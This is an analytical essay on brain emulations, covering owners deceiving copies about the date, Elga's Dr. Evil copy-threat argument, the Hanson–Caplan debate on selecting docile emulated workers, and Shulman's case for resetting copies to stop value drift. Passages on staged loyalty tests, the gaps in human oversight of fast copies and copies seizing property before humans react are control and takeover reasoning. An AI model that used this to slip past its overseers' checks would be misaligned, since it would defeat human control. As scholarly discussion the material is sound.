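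LoadBear's better arguments for keeping the terms rely less on his bargaining power than on the drawbacks of running him in secret. An owner who does so has to pay for the processing, gets no willing work out of him, and must eventually delete him to keep the secret. Depending on local law, the owner then risks charges of kidnapping, murder, genocide or copyright infringement. These charges require a state that cares about copies and can find them, and under such a state even a badly drafted contract might protect him. Otherwise, he depends on the owner preferring a willing worker to a sullen one.

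When a new copy of LoadBear wakes, he has not consented to the contract or even heard of it, because the saved state ends with his death in 2028. The copies already running have agreed to it for him, and they supply a script that breaks the news. The contract is therefore based on their prediction of what he will put up with. They may well be right that he will accept it, since they all started out as he does.

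### Lying to the copy

An owner who doesn't want to give a copy anything in return for its work can try to make it believe that the work already serves the copy's own goals. Owners do this routinely in *Lena* (2021), a short story by the writer qntm. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, which researchers made in 2031 from Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. Its figures, like LoadBear's, are invented.

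Most scans in the story wake up disoriented and then panic, and owners put them through unpleasant-sounding procedures before they will work. Acevedo's copies wake up in a good mood and don't need this. Owners have found by trial and error that they can keep a copy in that mood by telling it that the date is in the second quarter of 2033, which it takes to be an exciting early period of research on emulation. If they say 2031 or 2032, the copy gets suspicious because its surroundings are too good for the period. If they say the 2040s or later, it asks awkward questions about what has happened in the world, and from 2100 onwards it becomes sceptical or alarmed.

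The copy also expects to meet the original, Acevedo, who is dead. Owners usually tell it that he is overworked and can't be there this time. When a job requires the copy to know the real year, they give it a short, largely fictional history in which he is enjoying his retirement. Copies that find out he is dead are dismayed, withdraw and become reluctant to cooperate.

None of these lies changes what Acevedo's copy wants. It would like to contribute to pioneering research, and the false date makes ordinary labour look like a contribution. The firm could likewise tell Ana's copy that it is still Friday, that the scan has been postponed, and that one urgent set of accounts has to be done before she leaves. The copy's wish to be home by seven, which would make it refuse to work if it knew the truth, would then make it hurry.

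Even in the story, lying to Acevedo's copies doesn't keep them cooperative for long when the work is menial. When they spend about a third of their time on jobs such as driving vehicles, they start very well, but the quality of their work drops within 200 to 300 subjective hours. They revolt within another hundred, which is under seventeen days of their own time from the start. Other scans, made specifically for such jobs, work half the time or more and stay fairly docile for thousands of hours. Nothing in the story suggests that Acevedo's copies revolt because they have discovered the real date. They may simply be sick of the work, since a false belief can give a copy a reason to start a dull job without making it more interesting.

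A copy can also discover the lie through its work. Auditors look for inconsistencies in documents, so Ana's copy will probably notice an invoice from the following March. The firm could alter every date in the accounts, but then the copy couldn't audit them properly. The same problem arises in any job that requires knowledge of recent events. The lie would be easier to maintain if the copy sorted photographs, but that job doesn't require an accountant.

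In *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a discussion that stickynotememo started on the forum Hacker News, another user, TophWells, finds it odd that owners in the story repeat the cooperation procedure every time they start a copy. They could do it once, save the cooperative copy, and start all the others from there. This objection is hard to answer in Ana's case, since the firm can save a state whenever it likes. Saving a cooperative copy would also make the copy's position worse, because the firm wouldn't need a lie that works on most copies of Ana. It could try a thousand stories on a thousand copies and save one that believed its story and started work. A copy that began each day from that state would never have the chance to get sick of the job, though the firm would still have to keep its story consistent with the accounts.

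TophWells doesn't think the hole matters, because *Lena* is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and its technology only has to serve the story. qntm agrees about the subject. In a later essay, *"Lena" isn't about uploading*, he writes that the story presents a capitalist ideal in which a business has its workers' humanity "abstracted away behind an API" (the interface through which one program uses another). The business no longer sees its workers as human or has to think about their pensions, weekends or lunch breaks. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the essay on the forum MetaFilter, qntm comments that readers are entitled to their own opinion of what a story is about, and that he is too. Another participant replies that fiction can also usefully speculate about problems that might really arise.

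Both uses of *Lena* are reasonable. Its account of how managers talk about people they never meet draws on behaviour that anyone can observe. But no evidence supports it as a forecast of when a deceived copy would rebel, so estimates should not use its figure of 300 to 400 hours.

### Threatening someone who might be a copy

If firms commonly told copies that it was still the day of their scan, real people who were told the same thing would have reason to doubt it. Suppose Ana sits up on the scanner bed and a technician tells her the scan has been postponed. If she knows that the firm says this to two hundred copies in a room that looks the same, she should wonder whether she is one of them.

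In *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) describes a threat that relies on a person's doubt about whether he is the original or a copy. Dr. Evil, who cares only about himself, is in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defence Force, which never sends false messages, tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with exactly the same experiences. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, even though nobody can reach him in his base, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate.

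Dr. Evil learns from the message what is happening on the moon and on Earth, but not which of the two men he is. Elga proposes that if two people live in the same world and their situations feel exactly alike from the inside, each should consider it equally likely that he is either of them. So Dr. Evil should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate. He can't choose for only one of them, because both will reason the same way. With invented values of +20 for destroying the Earth, −20 for a real surrender, −100 for torture and 0 for good treatment, holding out is worth (½ × 20) − (½ × 100) = −40, and surrendering is worth −10.

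Elga supports the principle with a case about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, experimenters make a duplicate of him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al. If it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga thinks that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10% chance. Now let *p* be how likely the man would think it that he is Al if the experimenters woke both of them whatever the coin did. The probability of heads with Al awake is then 0.1*p*, and the probability of tails with the duplicate awake is 0.9(1 − *p*). Once he knows that only one of these can be true, heads has a 10% chance only if

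0.1*p* ÷ (0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is *p* = ½.

In *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?*, Brian Weatherson (2005) replies that Elga treats uncertainty as risk. Someone betting on a fair coin faces a risk because he has evidence of the odds. Al has no evidence about which man he is, which is different from having evidence that the odds are even. If there is no particular value that *p* should have, then waking up should also leave Al without a definite probability for heads, and Elga can't assume that it stays at 10%. Weatherson adds that the principle fails with infinitely many duplicates, since no equal probabilities for all of them add up to one.

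If Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil has no odds to calculate with, so holding out may not be a mistake. Surrendering may not be one either, since people don't usually need an exact probability of torture to fear it. Elga is uncomfortable with his own conclusion because Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by keeping hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then have had to conclude that he was probably one of those brains. The Force could respond with thousands of its own, and the outcome would depend on which side could maintain more.

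The firm can threaten a copy that knows it is a copy without relying on Elga's argument. The argument would be more useful against a copy that doesn't know whether its choices have any effect. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, Shulman suggests using staged situations to find out how loyal copies are. Suppose the firm stages 99 audits of a crooked client for every real one, and punishes any copy that tries to report him. By Elga's principle, a copy that discovers a crook should think it 99% likely that the audit is staged. If it cares only about itself, it will report him only if it would gain more than 99 times as much from exposing a real crook as it would lose from the punishment, so a mild punishment might be enough to keep it quiet.

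A copy that wants crooks caught, for everyone's sake, would be almost as easy to discourage, because in 99 cases out of 100 it would suffer the punishment and catch nobody. But some people would refuse to sign false accounts even if refusing did no good. If Ana is one of them, her copy has the same reason to refuse in a staged audit as in a real one, so adding more staged audits won't change its mind.

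Dr. Evil also knows that the Force never lies, whereas a copy knows only what Ana had heard about the firm by Friday afternoon. The firm can deceive one copy without the next one finding out. But if a newspaper reports the deception, people the firm scans afterwards may have read the story, and their copies would then have little reason to believe the firm's threats or promises.

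## Economic forecasts of whether copies would be chosen for docility

If Ana's copies are hard to persuade and risky to deceive, the firm could scan somebody else, perhaps an accountant whose copies would simply obey. Docility is a lasting readiness to obey without resistance, and selection means choosing which people or saved states to copy in large numbers. In 2016 the economists Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued on their blogs about whether owners would select for docility, drawing on research on employees, the history of slavery, and what a profit-seeking owner would do.

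### The workers in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* depends heavily on wages. A firm that can copy one good accountant any number of times will keep adding copies as long as each brings in more than it costs to run. If a copy costs $10 an hour to run and clients pay $30 an hour for its work, rivals will offer the same work for $25, then $15, until the price settles not far above $10. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once owners have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he assumes for this estimate that enough copies are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other.

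Most of these wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people, whom Hanson considers about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The first people copied would be volunteers at the peak of their careers, followed by promising children. He expects those chosen to be clever, determined, conscientious, agreeable and outgoing, to have few neurotic traits, and to get up early. Their copies would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

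In Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for Scientific American, Hanson says that copies get their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". They would therefore want mostly what humans want, even where the desire no longer serves a purpose. Owners might reduce a copy's interest in art, sex or parenting, but Hanson thinks they are unlikely to remove any major human capacity entirely. Owners probably wouldn't choose a copy who misses her children, but the copies they did choose would still understand why she misses them.

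Hanson's forecast already includes some selection for compliance. He expects most copies to end after a short task, so the economy needs people who don't mind that. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, explains that people who are relaxed about the deletion of one copy among thousands will volunteer, and that everyone else will lose out economically. Hanson also expects copies to flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than people do today.

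### Caplan's argument

According to Caplan (2016), the forecast depends entirely on which people get emulated, and no standard academic theory predicts who they would be. Hanson often reasons from what people typically do to what copies would do, but owners would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't mostly pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Both economists expect the copies to be workaholics, but they disagree about whether these workaholics would want anything for themselves.

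Hanson asked him for an actual argument instead of a vague appeal to the literature on slavery, and in July Caplan gave one in five steps:

1. Most people wouldn't see copies as human, so the law wouldn't either. Caplan thinks empathy exists mainly to help humans cooperate with other humans.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be one of their options.
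3. Apart from those barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that the owner doesn't know exactly what they can do. This applies especially if the owner can pick docile personalities in advance.
4. Copying would give the owner that knowledge. He could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieved, and threaten all the others with horrible pain if they achieved less.
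5. The owners' control wouldn't loosen later. Kindness would cost more and more as the economy grew, and copies bred for docility would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

Little of this argument is about selection, which comes in only when owners choose which brains to copy and when Caplan mentions docile personalities. The steps about sympathy, knowledge of ability and continued control are about how owners would treat their copies, although the step about control assumes that owners have already selected docile workers. Caplan gives his main reason why owners would select them in another post, where he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on torturing and scaring them into compliance.

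If that is right, an owner with docile copies has little use for the threats in step 4. A copy that works because it is terrified has a different motive from one that works because it likes to serve. Owners might use fear in some jobs and docility in others, but Caplan needs separate evidence for each. Evidence that fear works on captives wouldn't show that owners would look for docile people, and if anything would suggest that they don't need to.

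Caplan's conclusion is a little milder than Hanson's summary of it. He thinks a large majority of copies would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He also doubts that copies would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which humans are rich and safe and nobody suffers.

### Choosing people who obey

Hanson argues in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he and Caplan agree competition would favour whichever people, tweaks, training and work habits produced the most per subjective minute. He therefore thinks the best evidence of what copies would be like comes from the most productive people, living or historical, and says the ones he knows are nothing like robots. While writing *The Age of Em*, he consulted dozens of articles on what correlates with productivity, and none suggested that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs.

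Personality research gives Hanson some further support. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reports that psychologists class docility, along with being submissive, dependent and pliant, as passivity. Of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, passivity correlates most strongly with neuroticism. Passive people also tend to be more agreeable and less open to experience. Only their agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs. Neurotic people are less productive, and the effect of openness depends on the job.

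These correlations describe people in general, but an owner who can copy one person a million times needs to find only one suitable person. If docility, calmness and skill at accounting were unrelated, one person in a million would be in the top 1% for all three, or about 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Docile people tend to be less calm, so the true number would be lower, but probably not zero. An owner who chose for docility would mainly have to accept less skill, because the best accountant among a few thousand docile and calm people is unlikely to be the best in the world.

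A copy's value also depends on what the worker is docile about. Suppose an accountant called Ben never asks for a free evening and doesn't mind if the firm ends him, but refuses to sign accounts that don't add up. Copies of Ben would be very valuable to an auditing firm. Copies of someone who signed whatever the client put in front of him would be just as easy to manage, but useless as auditors. Hanson argues against docility because employers want creativity, initiative and persuasiveness, which all concern how people do their work, while Caplan's owner saves money on threats because his workers accept their conditions. Both could be right about Ben, but neither offers evidence of how common people like him are.

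Caplan's view is least plausible where it leaves copies with almost no personality. Hanson challenged Caplan to check a sample of pages from the book. Caplan picked 23 quotations and judged the book 80% wrong, after earlier saying it was at least 90% wrong. Hanson set four of the quotations aside and counted disagreement on 12 of the other 19, or 63%. He traced six of the 12 to Caplan's premise that copies would be like robots. In Hanson's summary, Caplan's copies would form groups only on command, would be upset only by disappointing their masters, and would never disagree with each other, so a firm could hardly use two of them to audit each other's work.

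An owner could test copies instead of deciding in advance which traits to select for. A firm could give copies of fifty candidates the same month of accounts to do, then duplicate the one that did best. One reader of Hanson's blog post *Oarsman Pay Parable* asked why anyone would bother torturing copies when they could copy the most successful ones in each environment. The firm would then select for results, and would get docility only to the extent that it improved those results.

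The firm also needs people who agree to a scan. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment for their copies or be killed against their will. But volunteers can be wrong about an owner, and an owner who breaks his promises still has their saved states. Hanson concedes in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved worker could fill a whole slave sector. He therefore thinks the outcome depends much less on who volunteers than on whether slavery is an efficient way to get work done.

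### Whether fear would work

In the book, Hanson argues that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it isn't very useful for motivating their workers. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because the workers would quit. A copy can't quit, so the research on motivating workers doesn't cover its situation. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't leave, worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. Hanson answers that slave labourers in Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for their productivity. Caplan agrees, but says the labour camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

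Caplan is right that free workplaces provide little evidence about captives, because a manager who used pain to motivate staff today would lose them before finding out whether it worked. But the bomb project is weak evidence too. The scientists may have had other reasons to work hard, and nobody knows how well they would have worked without the threat.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and describes four ways of dividing them. The last column applies each division to Ana's copy.

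| Package | How it divides control | What it could mean for a copy of Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner decides almost everything and uses pain, or the threat of it, to force work the worker dislikes | It checks invoices at a fixed rate and is hurt if it falls behind |
| Mixed control | The worker decides many of the details and keeps some income or status, and the owner rarely uses pain | It plans its own audit and earns free evenings |
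| Debt | The worker has to pay off a loan but mostly chooses its own job, location and living arrangements | It pays back the cost of starting it, and can move to another firm |
| Ransom | The worker and its associates buy the rights back, often by borrowing | Its siblings buy its freedom, and it repays them |

Full control suits jobs like rowing, mining and picking cotton, where the owner can easily see how hard someone works. *Oarsman Pay Parable* explains why it suits other jobs less well. Hanson imagines a boss who can watch every rower, then one who sees only the ship's speed, then one who learns only how long the voyage took. In the last case, rowing harder barely changes a rower's chance of punishment because so many other things affect the voyage's length, so even a terrible punishment may not make him row harder.

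Complex work has the same problem and others. Workers often know things about the job that their boss doesn't, and he has to give them a reason to use that knowledge. Angry workers can do damage that is hard to trace, and fear makes it harder to think clearly. Hanson therefore expects mixed control or debt to suit most jobs better than full control. He doubts that owning workers would add much to either arrangement, because he thinks slavery hurts motivation. He accepts that full control might be more efficient in some niches of a large economy.

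Caplan's tests on spare copies would help with only part of this. Suppose the firm plants 100 errors in a set of accounts and copies of Ana catch 95 on average. The firm now knows what Ana can do, but when one of her copies finds three errors in a real client's books, the firm doesn't know whether there was a fourth. Unlike an ordinary employer, it could give the same books to a sibling copy and compare the results. But that would double the cost of the audit, and two siblings with the same grudge might well skip the same invoice.

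Owners might also be able to motivate many copies by treating just one well. Alexander describes an owner who lets one copy take a holiday every day. Each morning the owner makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. All of them remember a life of constant holidays and start work in a good mood, although none will ever have another day off. This gives owners less reason to use terror, but it doesn't make the working copies' lives any better. Alexander also fears that an owner who could edit copies might control their sense of reward directly, and would then need neither holidays nor threats.

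### How much an owner could take

Hanson also argues that near-subsistence wages leave a slave owner little to take. The amount depends on how far wages exceed subsistence. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book, asked whether they would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. Someone, evidently Hanson, replied with a guess that 10% would be typical.

If a copy earns 10% more than its running costs, one that costs $10 an hour to run earns $11, and an owner who pays it nothing gains a dollar an hour. If resentment reduces its output by a tenth, it earns $9.90, and the owner would do better to rent the hardware to a free copy for $10. The owner would also lose the whole gain if every ten workers needed a supervisor with the same running cost.

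However, Hanson's summary of the book puts wages at up to four times the cost of hardware. At the top of that range, the copy would earn $40 an hour. An owner who took all of it could lose half the copy's output to resentment and still make $10 an hour after paying for hardware. The 10% and fourfold figures may not conflict, since subsistence could include things like rest and training as well as hardware. But the argument that slavery would be unprofitable, which is strong if the 10% figure applies, becomes very weak if wages are four times the cost of hardware.

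An owner could also take a copy's free time, as well as its wages. A copy that works 12 hours a day and sleeps for eight has four hours left. By taking those, the owner would get up to a third more work, as long as the copy didn't get tired. Hanson's copies that last only an hour have no free time to take.

### One check every 2.7 years

In a comment on Caplan's five steps, McCluskey doubts that owners would know their workers as well as Caplan supposes. He thinks they could only if the work stayed much the same for long stretches of the copies' subjective time. Hanson expects copies to typically run at a thousand times human speed. At that speed, if a human owner checks once a day, 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, pass between checks. McCluskey puts the gap at three or four years. He compares the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, and says this is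 hardly a situation in which slavery used to work well.

Top managers would run even faster, and McCluskey thinks they might do millennia of work between checks. Doing a millennium of work in a day would require running at about 365,000 times human speed, which is within the range Hanson considers.

The owner could pause the copies while he checked their work. At a thousand times human speed, they experience a week in about ten minutes. If he stopped them after every week and spent ten minutes reading, they would be idle half the time, and a competitor who trusted his workers would get twice as much work from the same hardware. The problem is smaller for most of Hanson's copies, because they end after about an hour. The firm can test a saved state thoroughly, and a copy started from it has little time to develop a grudge. The problem is greatest in jobs where the worker has to remember clients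 and suppliers for years.

An owner could also put copies in charge of other copies. A supervisor running at the same speed as the auditors could check their work every subjective hour, but the owner would still see the supervisor only once every 2.7 subjective years. Hanson's parable describes the same problem: it is hard to give junior bosses good incentives when senior bosses can't see what is going on.

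If the owner could find one person who was reliably loyal to him and hard on everyone else, he could copy that person into every supervisor's job. Then only the supervisor would need to be docile. I doubt such a person would be easy to find, because a supervisor has to exercise judgement for years without help.

McCluskey doubts that a copied supervisor would be hard on its staff, because he expects copied managers to empathize with copied employees for the same reason that human managers empathize with human ones. A copy that thought copies had no experiences worth caring about would also have no obvious reason to care about its own future. So even if Caplan is right that humans would feel little sympathy for copies, the copies' immediate bosses might feel a good deal. But Caplan notes that slave owners chose overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner of copies could do the same.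 Copied supervisors shorten the time between checks from years to hours, but the owner has to rely on their loyalty instead of the workers'.

The copies' speed also makes it harder to believe that the owners' control would never loosen. McCluskey expects a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one that gave its copied managers more discretion. He also asks what would stop copies from founding their own companies and getting rich before humans could react. Caplan would presumably answer that the law wouldn't let them own anything, but humans would have to enforce that law against copies that think a thousand times faster.

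Caplan argues that the speed of copies undermines Hanson's hope that humans could retire in comfort. He calculates that if each generation of copies had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over one human year would be around 40%, which corresponds to about a hundred generations. He doesn't fear this because he expects copies to be docile. The risk would give humans as a group a reason to select for docility even if it made copies less productive. A single firm would have much less reason to, because it would bear the whole loss of output but only a small part of the risk of a rebellion.

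### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about words. In October 2016 Caplan and Hanson debated whether robots would eventually "dominate the world" and eliminate humans' ability to earn wages. Hanson used "dominate" in a sense so weak that tractors already dominate farming, which surprised Caplan. They didn't reach agreement. Whether copies are conscious is also disputed, but the answer affects how bad Caplan's forecast would be more than whether it would come true.

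Historical cases offer some evidence of how fear affects captives who do complex work, but an owner of copies could test this much more directly, because he could compare the same person with and without the threat. He could start a hundred copies of one accountant from the same saved state, give them all the same accounts, and promise half of them a free evening while threatening the other half with pain. Even this experiment would miss errors that the owner didn't know to look for, and a one-day trial wouldn't show how three years of resentment would affect the accountant.

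Existing research methods could show whether calm, skilled people who accept poor conditions also accept bad instructions. How far wages would exceed running costs depends on technology and competition that don't exist yet. Sympathy for copies depends partly on psychology and partly on politics. Caplan expects people to treat copies much as they treat characters in a video game, and cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as a character turns out to be a machine. One of his readers objects that television is very weak evidence, and doubts that people would be so harsh to machines that can beg for their lives and write to their representatives.

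On the evidence the two economists give, Hanson has the better case about complex work, and Caplan is right that studies of people who can quit don't settle how captives would behave. Selection for profit would most likely produce a worker somewhat like Ben, who accepts conditions that Ana would refuse but still argues about the accounts. That is closer to Hanson's forecast than to Caplan's, but it also means that a lack of complaints would be poor evidence that conditions were good.

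Hanson has kept to his original view in later restatements. He published a revised edition in 2018 with 18% more text, and in his chapter summaries he still describes productive volunteers and says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he again describes a copy as a model that acts as the person would in the same situation. In the interview with Horgan he says that most copies would descend from a few hundred people, while his summaries put the number at about 1,000, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. In 2026 he was still giving a talk under the book's title, which the Foresight Institute recorded in Puerto Rico.

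In the book, Hanson assumes that when copies arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability, so copies will do most of the work. That assumption looked safer in 2016 than it does now. If other software took over the routine jobs first, copies would be left with the complex ones, where Hanson's case against full control is strongest. If it took over the complex jobs as well, owners would have little reason to copy either Ana or Ben.

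## Evolutionary arguments about resetting copies before their values change

Choosing someone like Ben determines only what his copies are like at the start. After three subjective years of working on ledgers, a copy of Ben might have grown attached to a client, lost faith in the firm, or become tired of being agreeable. Such gradual change in values or loyalties is called drift, and an owner could prevent most of it by never letting a copy run for long. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies who accepted such short runs would be so productive that competition would favour them.

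He calls a group of such copies a superorganism, meaning that its members are related and each is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. The abstract of a talk he gave in Oxford that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares these groups to social insects and to multicellular life. The comparison is loose in that worker bees evolved to serve the hive over a very long time, while copies of Ana would start with the wants of one accountant, and being identical wouldn't by itself make them devoted to each other.

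### A fresh copy for every job

The owner first saves a copy's state regularly and looks for the moment when it works best. Shulman notes that people's output varies dramatically with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and that they do no work while asleep. If Ana is sharpest at half past nine on a Tuesday, the firm can reuse the state saved then instead of employing her when she is tired or bored.

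The firm then finds out whom copies made from the saved state are loyal to. It starts duplicates, puts them through psychological tests and staged situations, and observes the emulation software directly. Every later copy from that state will start with the same motives as the duplicates did.

For each short task, the firm starts a copy, has it do the task, deletes it, and runs the next fresh copy on the same hardware. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so. Because each copy runs for a limited time, its values have little chance to diverge from the ones the firm tested. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, the firm can let a copy learn what the job requires, save its state, and start copies from there to do the separate parts.

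Nick Bostrom, in *Life in an algorithmic economy*, part of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives further reasons for ending copies often. Erasing a tired copy in the evening and starting a rested one may be cheaper than running the tired one through the night. An owner might also reset workers in sensitive positions to stop them from conspiring. The loss of memory would hardly matter in some jobs, since a trained customer service agent may need to remember anything new for only twenty minutes. But writing a book would be difficult for a copy that forgot the earlier chapters every night.

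Forgetting could even help an auditor. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other and let joint teams of copies inspect their territory. If the teams are regularly reset to a saved state, neither country has to fear that the inspectors will use what they learn to help an attack. Similarly, a copy of Ana that the firm resets after each client can't tell one client about another. A firm might therefore reset its copies every evening even if it didn't doubt their loyalty.

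### Why competition might favour superorganisms

The argument is evolutionary because some lineages of copies would multiply while others died out. Suppose hardware rents for $10 an hour, and copies that look after their own interests do $10 of work an hour. A lineage that accepts deletion and does $12 of work an hour can pay up to $12 for the same hardware. Once it bids the price above $10, the other copies can't afford the hardware they need to run. Shulman thinks that under intense competition even a modest advantage would be enough to displace other copies, so superorganisms could make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

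Superorganisms might also improve faster. An owner could train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build the next generation from the ones that did best, and delete the rest. This is much easier if the copies being deleted don't object. A superorganism could also keep its profits up by limiting how much it copies itself, without needing patents or courts to restrain its members.

Shulman thinks regulation might not last, because economies run on copies might double in size within weeks, and a country that banned superorganisms could quickly fall behind one that allowed them. Superorganisms could also take more risks in war. He imagines a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about themselves would face a 90% chance of death, but a superorganism could replace the dead once it had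 new hardware, so for it the losses would be no worse than ordinary deletion.

Bostrom points out that the size of the advantage depends on the law. If owners may not delete copies without their consent, a firm whose copies insist on living has to pay for their upkeep long after it has any work for them, while a firm with willing copies does not. If owners may delete anyone, the advantage is smaller, though willing copies still save the owner from having to overcome resistance. Ana's firm can delete her copies whenever it likes, so it can get most of the gain even if they are unwilling. Competition would therefore favor willing copies least where owners have the most power.

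### Why a copy might accept deletion

Shulman suggests three motives. The first is a broad view of survival, on which deletion isn't death. If Parfit's relation R is what matters, a copy might see being replaced by last night's saved state as no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman cites the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which slightly more philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation than the view that they die. The 2020 survey found the reverse. He acknowledges that the question covers only a person's later selves, not siblings. If the firm ends one copy at five o'clock and starts a fresh one at six, the two are siblings, because the second doesn't continue the first one's day.

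A copy might also accept deletion out of devotion to a cause. Shulman writes that a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her life's projects. But soldiers usually accept a risk of death rather than certain death, and they do so for something they think important. Ana would give up a great deal for her children, but her copy would accept deletion at five o'clock for their sake only if it believed that this helped them.

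The third motive is impartial concern for outcomes. Someone with this motive might approve of replacing one copy with another that will do more good. An owner shouldn't rely on it too much, though, since a copy with the same motive would have a reason to refuse if it thought the firm was doing harm.

One commenter on Overcoming Bias points out that copies can share the same values and still be unwilling to sacrifice themselves, if they all believe that the individual comes first. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether institutions could keep the same values for millions of years, raises a similar problem: copies of one brain could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Resetting the copies wouldn't prevent this, because two hundred fresh copies of Ana would still compete for the one call home.

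Shulman thinks even a person who cared only about her own future selves would want her copies to care about each other. Suppose A will be copied into B and C, and cares equally about both. B could give up a free evening worth 3 so that C gets something worth 5. A wants B to do this because the total rises by 2. But if B cares only about herself, she will keep the evening. A therefore gets more of what she wants if B and C each care as much about the other as about themselves.

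This gives A a reason to change her copies, but B has no reason to let her, because B has inherited A's concern for her own future selves and C isn't one of B's future selves. A would do better to change herself before the copying, when she has no siblings to make sacrifices for. Shulman suggests experimenting with training to strengthen these motives, but nobody knows how well that would work. Even if B cared about C as much as itself, that might not be enough, since B would give up its life if C gained more than B lost, but not just because the firm had run out of invoices.

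Ana isn't in A's position either, since she goes home and may not care much about B or C. A participant in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, observes that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what would happen to the copy. The obvious candidates are egoists who don't identify with their copies. They would be easy to recruit, but their copies would also be egoists, and so very poorly suited to a superorganism.

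### Hanson's reply

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, though perhaps not much better, and he thinks shared values take a lot of effort to achieve and maintain. He suspects that Shulman imagines a mind's values as a small file that would take up almost no space in each copy. In a large mind, values may not separate easily from everything else. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He adds that values are better integrated within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team than across a nation.

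An owner could avoid these differences by running only brief copies from a single source, but Hanson expects that to greatly reduce innovation. Suppose one copy of Ana learns the shipping business and another learns insurance. The firm may have no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows both. It could choose whichever copy does best on average across both jobs, but that copy may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

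Hanson also doubts that testing could find much more loyalty without a loss of something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped human minds for loyal teams. As with docility, an owner could avoid much of this loss by finding one unusual person to copy.

Hanson argues that property rights, trade and contracts agreed before copying could instead provide most of the gains. The threat of starvation has long been enough to make farmers use their land efficiently, without a superorganism. Copies would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other people, and applying the same rights between copies of the same person would take little extra effort. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of copies would be somewhat larger than today's. He does expect workers in the same trade to be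 copies of one intensively trained person, and to coordinate a bit better as a result.

Bostrom's partial answer to the problem of merging is that a group could start from one versatile person and train some copies as accountants and others as electrical engineers. The group would then have a variety of skills, though not of talents. But each copy has to run long enough to learn its trade, and its values can drift during that time.

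Contracts would also do less for Ana's copies than for the copies Hanson has in mind, because the firm controls every message a copy sends and could stop it from asking anyone to enforce them. Hanson's doubts about shared values are a convincing objection to a civilisation-wide superorganism, but they matter less for a single firm, which only needs its copies to stay much the same until the evening.

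### A hundred days with and without resets

How much a reset costs in lost learning depends on the job. In an invented example, one unit is what an ordinary copy of Ana does on its first day. The firm can start each day from a peak state that produces 1.5 units and reset it every evening. Or it can keep one copy running that starts at 1 unit and gains 0.01 units a day by learning. Over 100 days, the two methods produce

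100 × 1.5 = 150 units with resets, and

1.00 + 1.01 + … + 1.99 = 149.5 units with learning.

The totals are almost the same, but the copy that kept learning is now a much better auditor. It matched the daily output of the fresh copies on day 51, its total equals theirs on day 101, and by day 200 it has produced 399 units against their 300. In general, if the peak state adds *a* units a day and learning raises daily output by *g* units each day, the totals are equal after 1 + 2*a*/*g* days. If *g* is 0.001, as it might be for a job with little to learn, that takes 1,001 days.

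The learning copy eventually produces more than resets only if it stays loyal. If copies of Ana reliably stopped cooperating after 60 days, each would produce 77.7 units for the firm, compared with 90 from resets over the same period.

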